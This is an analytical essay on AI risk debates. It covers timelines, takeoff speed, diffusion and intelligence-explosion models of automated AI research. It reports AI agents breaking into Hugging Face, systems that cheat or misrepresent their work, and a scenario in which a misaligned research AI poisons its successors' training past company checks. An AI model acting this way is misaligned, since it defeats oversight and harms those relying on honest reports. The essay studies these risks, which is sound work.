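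In an August interview summarised in Huxiu's *Sam Altman最新访谈* (2026), Altman admitted that he had underestimated the inertia of people and the economy. When GPT-4 appeared in 2023, he had expected it to upend the software industry quickly. Three years later he was still copying and pasting text and keeping to-do lists by hand, although he had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. This doesn't contradict his earlier statement, which was about what AI can do rather than how soon people use it.

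By November Altman was asking for limits on how smart superintelligence may become relative to people. In a post quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), he says the limits could rise as safety measures and human capabilities improve. OpenAI proposed basing thresholds partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a language model predicts text. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the company writes that even a perfectly aligned AI that is vastly beyond human understanding "may also be beyond our control", a premise that does not depend on when such an AI arrives.

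So Altman became more openly worried while he expected a faster takeoff and a slower spread of AI through the economy. If slow diffusion were enough to reassure people, it should have reassured him. But his case doesn't show that the faster takeoff caused the change, because OpenAI's agents had also broken into Hugging Face in the meantime. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in rules that bind its rivals too, since it says that its pause in September came at a "real competitive cost".

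### AI as a normal technology

The best-known argument for calm relies on diffusion, the spread of a technology into use. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make it in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, tools that changed the world, and oppose treating AI as a separate species. By "normal" they do not mean mundane or predictable, as they had to explain to some readers in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025).

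Like Sarma and colleagues, they separate the invention of a technology from its products and its diffusion. A breakthrough speeds up invention, but diffusion can go only as fast as people and institutions change their habits.

*AI as Normal Technology* argues that AI's diffusion "lags decades behind innovation" in fields such as medicine and law. *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?*, a blog post that compares the essay with *AI 2027*, quotes this passage. Regulation also limits how quickly the riskiest uses can spread. In the United States, for example, the Food and Drug Administration supervises medical devices.

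These delays leave time for correction. Suppose a diagnostic system takes ten years to spread through a country's hospitals, and each serious fault takes six months to find and repair. Developers get twenty chances to improve the system before most patients depend on it, no matter how early researchers invented it. Narayanan and Kapoor can therefore accept rapid progress in AI and still reject Bengio's conclusion that people may run out of time. Bengio thinks the safeguards have to be ready by the time human-level AI arrives. Narayanan and Kapoor put that deadline much later, when institutions have handed important work over to AI, and they expect the institutions to build the safeguards as they go.

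They also reject the classical premise that an AI system will become able to stop people from correcting it. The outline of *AI as Normal Technology* calls superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" and recommends resilience, a society's ability to absorb failures, as the main defence against catastrophe.

Software engineering provides some evidence for the claim about diffusion. Commenting on a chart that Anthropic published in September 2026, Narayanan wrote that AI now writes nearly all the code at many companies, which people had expected to make engineers obsolete. The companies still need engineers. They release software moderately faster, and it is unclear whether their users are better off. New code needs no factory and usually no licence, so AI should affect software sooner than almost any other field. But this is evidence about how slowly the benefits arrive, and harm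 could arrive at a different speed.

In his keynote *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, for example through recursive self-improvement. Commenting on the chart, he predicted that even if AI did every task that anyone could specify, people would still have to do the hard-to-formalise work between the tasks. He considers this human bottleneck essential for staying in control. Control could break down if AI improved itself in a closed loop without people, and he thinks governments should regulate such loops. He is calm because he expects people to remain part of the process, and he would have reason to worry if they were removed, whenever that happened.

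### Harm before diffusion

Slow adoption of AI protects people only from harms that depend on adoption. The company that builds an AI system can use it the same day, without finding a customer or applying for a licence. Cotra and Piper, in *Continuous doesn't mean slow*, argue that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its own staff could multiply its workforce by 100,000. If these AI workers did AI research, they might develop vastly superhuman systems in under a year. Hospitals and law firms could still be deciding by then whether to buy an earlier system.

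The forecast of under a year depends on how much so many more workers would speed up research, which nobody knows. But the reply to Narayanan and Kapoor requires only that a system can become dangerous while its developer is still training or testing it. The attack on Hugging Face showed that this can happen on a small scale. The speed of diffusion made no difference there, because no customer was involved. OpenAI's *Introducing AI Futures* cites the incident as a reason to take seriously risks that don't begin with malicious people.

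Defenders of the normal-technology view can answer that people were still in charge, since OpenAI's staff eventually stopped the agents and tightened the company's controls. A laboratory, like other institutions, can keep enough human checks in its research to notice when something goes wrong. But a company racing its rivals has a reason to remove checks that slow it down. Diffusion through the economy is slow because millions of organisations have to change, whereas a single company can remove the checks in its own laboratory unless a regulator requires them.

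*AI 2027* describes another way around the speed limits. In its scenario, as *Is runaway AI coming in years or decades?* recounts, the American and Chinese governments create special economic zones where AI companies can operate without the usual regulations. These zones would remove some legal barriers, but governments would have to choose to create them, and voters might object.

### LeCun's later date

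Yann LeCun is calm about the danger and also doubts that human-level AI is close on the present path. At a summit in India in February 2026, he and Demis Hassabis questioned whether current AI architectures could reach human level at all, according to Hindustan Times' *Couple of years away from superintelligence*. Altman predicted at the same event that early superintelligence might be a couple of years away. Doubting current architectures doesn't by itself make a person calm, since seven months later Hassabis supported the direction of Amodei's proposal to slow AI development.

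LeCun's reasons for not being alarmed mostly concern what happens once capable AI exists. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used several language models to split what guests on Lex Fridman's podcast had said about AI into separate premises. In their breakdown, LeCun concludes that catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. He argues that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies. If an AI system tries to manipulate someone, he says, that person's own AI assistant will be at least as smart and will block the attempt, as a spam filter blocks spam. He adds that breakthroughs spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead.

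LeCun could keep all these reasons even if he came to expect human-level AI next year. They would fail if the takeoff were fast and one developer led it, because an assistant can't filter out an attacker far more capable than itself.

### Alarm without a date

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are among the most alarmed people in the debate, but their main argument doesn't forecast when superintelligence will arrive. The title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional, like Good's argument about the intelligence explosion. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them, and so cannot choose what the systems will want. They also argue that developers can practise on systems too weak to overpower humanity, but that what they learn has to work the first time they apply it to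 a system strong enough to do so.

This last step also makes their argument depend less on a fast takeoff. Even if capability rises gradually, at some point an AI system becomes able to win for the first time. Slow progress gives people more practice before then, which may help, but the methods still have to work in conditions where nobody has tested them. Yudkowsky does expect a fast takeoff, and Soares also expects sharp changes. Altman hoped that releasing weaker systems first would smooth out such changes, but Soares doubts it would do much.

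Others were also alarmed without having short timelines. Stuart Russell wanted researchers to start work even though he thought superintelligent AI was about eighty years away, and Hinton already doubted that people could control AI when he expected it no sooner than 2070.

### The positions in a grid

People who expect both short timelines and a fast takeoff are easy to find. In *AI 2027*, AI becomes a superhuman programmer, then a superhuman researcher and then a superintelligence, all within months. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, with a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better.

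| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff or none | Speed left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early arrival | *AI 2027*: alarmed; Christiano in 2026: alarmed; Altman in 2026: wants limits | People described by Cotra: unworried; Altman's preference in 2023: dangerous, but the safest combination | Bengio in 2023: alarmed |
| Late arrival or no fixed date | Bostrom in 2014: alarmed; Yudkowsky and Soares: alarmed | LeCun: unworried; Hanson: unworried; Narayanan and Kapoor: calm while people remain in the loop | Russell in 2019: alarmed |

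A short timeline isn't necessary for alarm, since Bostrom, Russell, and Yudkowsky and Soares all make their case without one. It probably isn't sufficient either, though the evidence for this is weaker. The people who have short timelines but aren't worried are mostly ones Cotra describes without naming, and some of them use a lenient definition of human-level AI. Altman's reasoning in 2023 also suggests that a short timeline isn't sufficient, because he thought an early date could make the world safer if it came with a slow takeoff.

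Everyone in the column for fast takeoff is worried to some degree, but this is only weak evidence that speed is what alarms people, because the table contains just a few prominent people, chosen because they have stated their positions clearly. It also leaves out Sarma, who thought a fast takeoff would be less disruptive than a slow one if the AI already had the right goals.

The grid also leaves out other premises on which people disagree. Koçak and colleagues compared LeCun with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who believes that nobody can control superintelligence permanently. Both consider human extinction unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology. They differ over how fast AI's capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from its failures, and the grid includes only the first of these disagreements. Yampolskiy compares permanent control to a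 perpetual motion machine because it would require the most complex software ever written to run without a bug for a hundred years or more. If he is right, he has reason to be alarmed in every cell of the grid.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and about three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the speaker never stated and the language models inferred. Still, the comparison helps to explain why people react so differently to the same date. Bengio already understood Russell's argument that people could lose control of AI, and he became alarmed when his date moved closer. LeCun believes that people could correct the failures of advanced AI as they appear, so an earlier date would mainly mean starting those corrections sooner.

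## Automated AI research as a new basis for fast takeoff

In 2023 Bengio left open how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and Hinton's argument about control didn't depend on the answer. Both men co-authored a paper dated 28 September 2026 on how fast AI could advance. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses what could happen once AI systems do the research and development (R&D) that produces better AI systems. It defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration, driven by AI itself, that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors also include Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning.

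### From one AI researcher to millions

I. J. Good imagined machines that design better machines. Chan and colleagues focus on software, meaning the algorithms, data and code that turn computing power into a capable AI system. AI could also help design better chips, which could then be used to build better AI, but chips take years to design and manufacture, while a company can put an improved AI system to work on research almost as soon as the system is trained.

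The loop starts when AI systems can do the work of AI researchers, because a company can then run as many copies as its computers allow. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run 20 million, give or take a factor of ten, whereas the leading companies now employ thousands of researchers. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens (words or fragments of words) a day. The estimate divides that total by 500,000, which is about how many tokens models generated on a benchmark of AI research tasks in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. It assumes that an AI system that matched an expert researcher would need no more computing power than today's models. Using all of OpenAI's capacity this way would also leave none for customers, but even 1 per cent of it would be enough for 200,000 researchers.

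This workforce then looks for software improvements. Some let the same computers run more copies, and others make each copy more capable. Either kind enlarges the effective workforce for the next round of research.

Grace objected that technology already helps to improve technology without causing explosive progress, as when engineers use fast chips to design faster ones. Chan and colleagues think AI may differ because it could take over so much of the work. Faster chips speed up some of the engineers' tasks, but people still do the rest at the old speed. If AI did all the research, an improvement in AI could speed up all of it.

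### When the loop speeds up and when it fades

Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so each further doubling of software efficiency takes more work than the last. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson write that for progress to accelerate, software has to improve faster than the research effort needed for further improvements grows.

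If efficiency doubled four times while research effort doubled three times, each doubling took about 1.7 times as much effort as the one before. Once AI does all the research on a fixed number of computers, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers. With twice the workforce and 1.7 times the work, the next doubling takes 84 per cent as long as the last. But if efficiency had doubled three times while effort doubled four times, each doubling would need 2.5 times as much effort as the one before, and the next would take 26 per cent longer even with twice the workforce.

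Eth and Davidson estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every six months. The two cases start from that rate but soon diverge.

| Doubling of efficiency | Time taken if software outpaces effort (*r* = 1.33) | Time taken if effort outpaces software (*r* = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6 months | 6 months |
| 2nd | 5 months | 7.6 months |
| 3rd | 4.2 months | 9.5 months |
| 5th | 3 months | 15 months |
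| 10th | 1.3 months | 48 months |

Here *r*, the *returns to research effort*, is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of effort. If *r* is above 1, progress accelerates; if it is exactly 1, the pace stays the same; and if it is below 1, progress slows down. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take 31 months in the accelerating case and more than 17 years in the slowing one.

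Chan and colleagues write the same condition as a formula that economists use for innovation:

rate of change of *Q* = *Q*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*Q* is the quality of the software and *E* is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much extra researchers add, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research and its workforce grows in proportion to *Q*, then

growth rate of *Q* = constant × *Q*^(λ − β)

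Growth therefore speeds up if λ is greater than β, which is the same as saying that *r* = λ/β is greater than 1.

Chan and colleagues take the values from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data from three areas of AI research and found central estimates of *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. On average λ was 1.40 and β was 1.01, so each doubling would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

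This calculation leaves out the immediate boost from millions of new AI researchers because it starts from today's pace, but it also assumes that neither computing power nor data runs short, which favours faster progress. The estimates of *r* are also very uncertain. Their 90 per cent intervals are 0.73 to 2.1, 0.38 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so in two of the three areas they include values at which progress would slow down.

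The average λ of 1.40 is also suspicious, because it would mean that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord 2026) explains that λ is at most 1 in economists' usual model, because people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. One possible reason for the high estimate is that computing power grew alongside the number of researchers, so some gains attributed to researchers may have come from computers. Chan and colleagues warn that this would make *r* look too high. If λ is really 1 and *r* stays the same, the tenfold acceleration takes about 23 months instead of 17, but it never happens if the correction also pushes *r* below 1.

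Other errors could make estimates of *r* too low. Most estimates leave out improvements developers make after a model's main training. They also treat a more capable AI researcher as equal to some number of ordinary ones, although perhaps no number of mediocre researchers could replace a genius.

### Ord's minimum time for each round

If Chan and colleagues' sequence continued forever, every later doubling would fit into the two months after month 17, and software would be infinitely good after about 19 months. Nobody seriously expects this. Chan and colleagues say that *r* must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits, and Ord looks for factors that might slow the process sooner.

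Ord's main point is that the usual formula treats improvement as continuous, although each cycle of a feedback loop takes time. When a microphone stands 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the howl gets louder in steps of about a tenth of a second, the time the sound takes to reach the microphone. Ord calls the equivalent delay in AI research the *generation time*. It may be seconds for a change to the software around a model, months for a better training method, and decades for a new way of making chips.

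Ord proves that capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. A toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff meets this condition. In it, the first doubling of computer speed takes two years, the next takes one because the AI researchers now think twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into four years. Ord thinks real generation times would reach a minimum. He finds it plausible that growth would accelerate for a while, settle at a very fast but steady rate, and finally level off.

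An explosion within this limit could still be dangerous. If each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last, cutting the generation time from a year to three months, about as long as a large training run takes now, raises the yearly growth in capability from 2-fold to 16-fold. Cutting it to one month raises the growth to 4,096-fold. How much time people have to respond depends on the minimum generation time, and hardly at all on whether capability could in theory become infinite.

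Ord also questions what the models measure. He says Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek (2026) start from AI that does research as well as a human and then model how efficiently it runs. This produces more and more workers of the same quality, so Ord calls it a labour explosion. He treats the result as something of a lower bound, because those workers could also try to make AI more intelligent. But he doubts that even unlimited efficiency would make AI better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks that a program can score, such as mathematics problems. AI might stop improving where nobody can score the answers, and a company could then have a billion AI researchers with the same weakness.

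### What the loop could run short of

Automated AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas as well as to think. According to an analysis by Whitfill and Wu that Chan and colleagues cite, an explosion through software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't solve this by itself, because it reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for training runs by the same factor. Researchers have sometimes predicted the behaviour of large models from very small ones, which would save computing power, but ideas that work on small models can also fail on large ones. Chan and colleagues say that more data would be needed to settle the question.

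Data could also run short, because the supply of internet text is on course to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and coding, developers avoid this problem by letting models generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. AI research suits this method fairly well, since an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure the result. In biology, by contrast, the answers often have to come from slow experiments on living things.

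Some research tasks may also resist automation. As with safety research, the tasks left to people limit how much AI can speed up the work. Even if AI did its share instantly, it would have to do 90 per cent of AI research without help to make the research ten times faster. Chan and colleagues cite a theoretical result from Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek that research on software and hardware together can in principle accelerate explosively despite such tasks, provided that automation advances fast enough. But they know of no data on which tasks will stay difficult to automate or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

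### How much has AI research sped up?

The automation of AI research has moved quickly. Anthropic reports that AI wrote more than 80 per cent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. AI completed 1 per cent of the company's R&D with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August. The best systems can now do research tasks that take experts hours or days, whereas in 2023 they could do tasks that take a few seconds.

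By the same arithmetic, if AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with much of the other 74 per cent, so the real effect could be larger. This fits METR's finding in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Without that additional help, AI would have to do about half the work instantly to have the same effect.

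But even a lasting doubling would not show that an explosion had begun. A tool that makes every researcher twice as productive doubles the speed of progress, which then stays at the new rate. In an explosion, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, even if the company hires nobody and buys no more computers. Cunningham and colleagues, in a July 2026 paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, call this *self-sustaining acceleration*. Chan and colleagues, drawing on that paper, say that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold for such acceleration, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

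AI companies keep buying chips, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the companies' overall rate of progress. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI systems that do research. This would allow a better estimate of *r*. Ord suggests that companies should also report their generation times. He warns that nobody can tell from a limited period of growth whether it will end in a mathematical explosion. For example, growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 in the next and 30 in the one after is accelerating, but it would never become infinite if the pattern continued.

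There is also plenty of evidence that AI systems are less capable researchers than the headline figures suggest. They sometimes disobey instructions, cheat or misrepresent their work. OpenAI's GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks from the company's own research that experienced staff can finish in hours or days. One automated system generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review, but this was at a workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference. Systems that score well on benchmarks don't always make people more productive.

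Chan and colleagues nevertheless say that some tentative extrapolations project that AI will complete months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations rely on METR's *time horizon*, the length of tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take humans. It doubled about every seven months at first and has doubled about every three months since 2024. The longest tasks in METR's set take 16 hours. Getting from there to 500 hours, about three months of full-time work, takes five doublings, or 15 months at the recent rate and 35 at the older one. Ord adds that even an infinite time horizon would show only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the set. The system might still be unable to learn continually or think creatively, and research may require both.

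The paper describes the evidence as preliminary, "mixed and in some cases indirect". Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers, executives warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reports that the paper's authors consider an explosion far from certain. The paper concludes that there is a coherent route to one and that the stakes justify preparing for it.

Their agreement is also weaker evidence for the models than it looks. Eth, Davidson and Korinek, who built several of the models, are among the 22 authors. Pachocki and Clark work for companies that stand to gain if investors believe AI can do research, although they also ask governments to supervise those companies more closely. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that the authors wrote in a personal capacity.

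### Which functions come back

GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a short summary of the paper, warns of years of progress compressed into months, little or no human oversight, and modest leads that become decisive. This shares much with the classical argument, but a takeoff that needs seventeen months to reach ten times today's pace of progress would be moderate on Bostrom's scale, not fast. It also doesn't require a sudden jump, because Eth and Davidson assume only ordinary software improvements that feed back into research.

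Even a moderate takeoff would leave people little time to react. The EU's AI Act will have taken more than seven years to come fully into effect. At ten times today's pace, AI would make seventy years' worth of progress in that time. Some defences could speed up along with the threats. In hacking, AI can help both sides, though defenders may have to wait for slower human organisations to make decisions. In biology, AI could speed up the design of viruses and vaccines equally, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.

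Trial and error would also become much harder. If AI progressed ten times as fast, the year that Cotra's forecast allows for learning from visible failures would shrink to about five weeks. OpenAI's correction took four months, so developers would not finish one in that time unless they also learned to make them much faster. AI might help with this, but Chan (2026), writing six months before the joint paper, thought it unclear whether safety research would keep pace with capabilities research. People who no longer take part in AI research may also lose the expertise to find faults. Ord also argues that if every new model is far more capable than the last, society gets no chance to learn from the harm that models in between would have done.

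Speed does less to explain why no visible failure would come first. One of Chan and colleagues' main examples is the attack on Hugging Face, which was a very visible failure. Olson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. But the new argument describes another way a fault could stay hidden. A misaligned AI system that does research could "poison" the development of its successors. Bostrom's system had to behave well until it was strong enough to win, whereas this one would only have to slip its goals into a stronger system's training while people were paying too little attention. It would still have to get past whatever checks the company had kept.

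The claim about modest leads follows because the same lead in time is a larger advantage when software improves faster. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models are four months behind the best closed ones. If software becomes twice as good every 4.5 months, a four-month lead makes the leader's software 1.9 times as good as its rival's. If the doubling is ten times as fast, the same lead makes it about 470 times as good. Copying could narrow the gap, and Chan and colleagues mention the spread of technology among the things that might preserve checks on power. They are also thinking mostly of a state or company that uses AI to dominate others, while Bostrom's dominant power was the AI itself.

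Outsiders have almost the same reason to act early as in earlier arguments for fast takeoff. Legal and institutional safeguards can take years to establish, so Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare them in advance and activate them as evidence of danger emerges.

All of this depends on *r* staying above 1 and on having enough computing power and data. If the feedback loop dies out, AI could still do most of its own research, but that would no longer be a reason to expect fast takeoff.

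### A date and a speed in one argument

The new argument combines a claim about timelines, that AI systems able to do AI research will arrive soon, with a claim about takeoff speed, that progress will accelerate sharply once they arrive. Bengio and Bostrom had used these claims separately.

There is more evidence about when AI research will be automated than about how much automation will accelerate AI. Lermen (2026), a preprint from June, reports that Pachocki expects a fully automated research system by 2028, and that Clark gives a 60 per cent chance that AI R&D will need no humans by the end of that year. Both men represent companies trying to build such systems. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, finds empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but says that how much this will accelerate AI is "less understood". If Clark is right, and we assume for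 illustration that automation has a 50 per cent chance of setting off an intelligence explosion, the chance that one happens this way by the end of 2028 is 30 per cent.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. If AI takes over AI research in 2028 and progress stays at its present rate, people still face Bengio's problem of having too few years to prepare. If both claims are true, people face an early arrival and a fast takeoff, which was the worst combination in the earlier model of preparation time.

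The period before human-level AI also becomes harder to separate from the period after it. Chan and colleagues think companies may automate AI research before most other work, because it is digital, its results are easy to measure and AI companies know it best. AI could then be excellent at AI research while still below human level elsewhere. If progress accelerated at that point, human-level AI would arrive sooner and the time from there to superintelligence would be shorter. A forecaster might record the first effect as a shorter timeline and the second as a faster takeoff, although automated AI research had caused both.

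This means a delay has to lengthen the takeoff itself. The 2023 open letter asked for a pause that would postpone more powerful systems, whereas GovAI lists a speed limit on the growth of capabilities, which would slow the takeoff. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones is a small measure of this kind, since it adds two weeks to each generation. The wait slows the company by about 13 per cent if a generation otherwise takes three months, and by half if it otherwise takes two weeks.

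### Was the replacement temporary?

Fast takeoff was central to the case for AI risk in 2014, gave way to short timelines around 2023 and had returned by September 2026. But Hinton and Bengio had never rejected the idea. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, they and the computer scientist Andrew Yao have warned that AI able to replicate and improve itself could threaten humanity's existence within our lifetime.

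Machine learning scientists changed their view of when an intelligence explosion might happen more than their view of whether it was possible. Hinton wrote on X on 3 October that the idea was old, but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it might happen soon, according to 董's article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. He had said something similar in 2023 about AI smarter than people. In both cases, a distant possibility became alarming when it seemed closer, so the argument from short timelines helped to revive the argument from fast takeoff.

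At least for Hinton and Bengio, then, short timelines replaced fast takeoff as the main emphasis only temporarily, but their argument still does not depend on fast takeoff. Chan and colleagues warn that an explosion would bring forward dangers such as biological attacks and loss of control, and many of those dangers would also arrive at today's pace, only later. If *r* turns out to be below 1, Bengio can return to his 2023 argument without changing a premise.

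The new argument for fast takeoff is also easier to test than the old one. Bostrom gave no date, so a year without an intelligence explosion could not count against his argument. Chan and colleagues expect much more automation of AI research within a few years. If companies automate nearly all of it and progress doesn't accelerate, the case for a software-driven explosion will be much weaker, and researchers could learn this in time for people to use the result.
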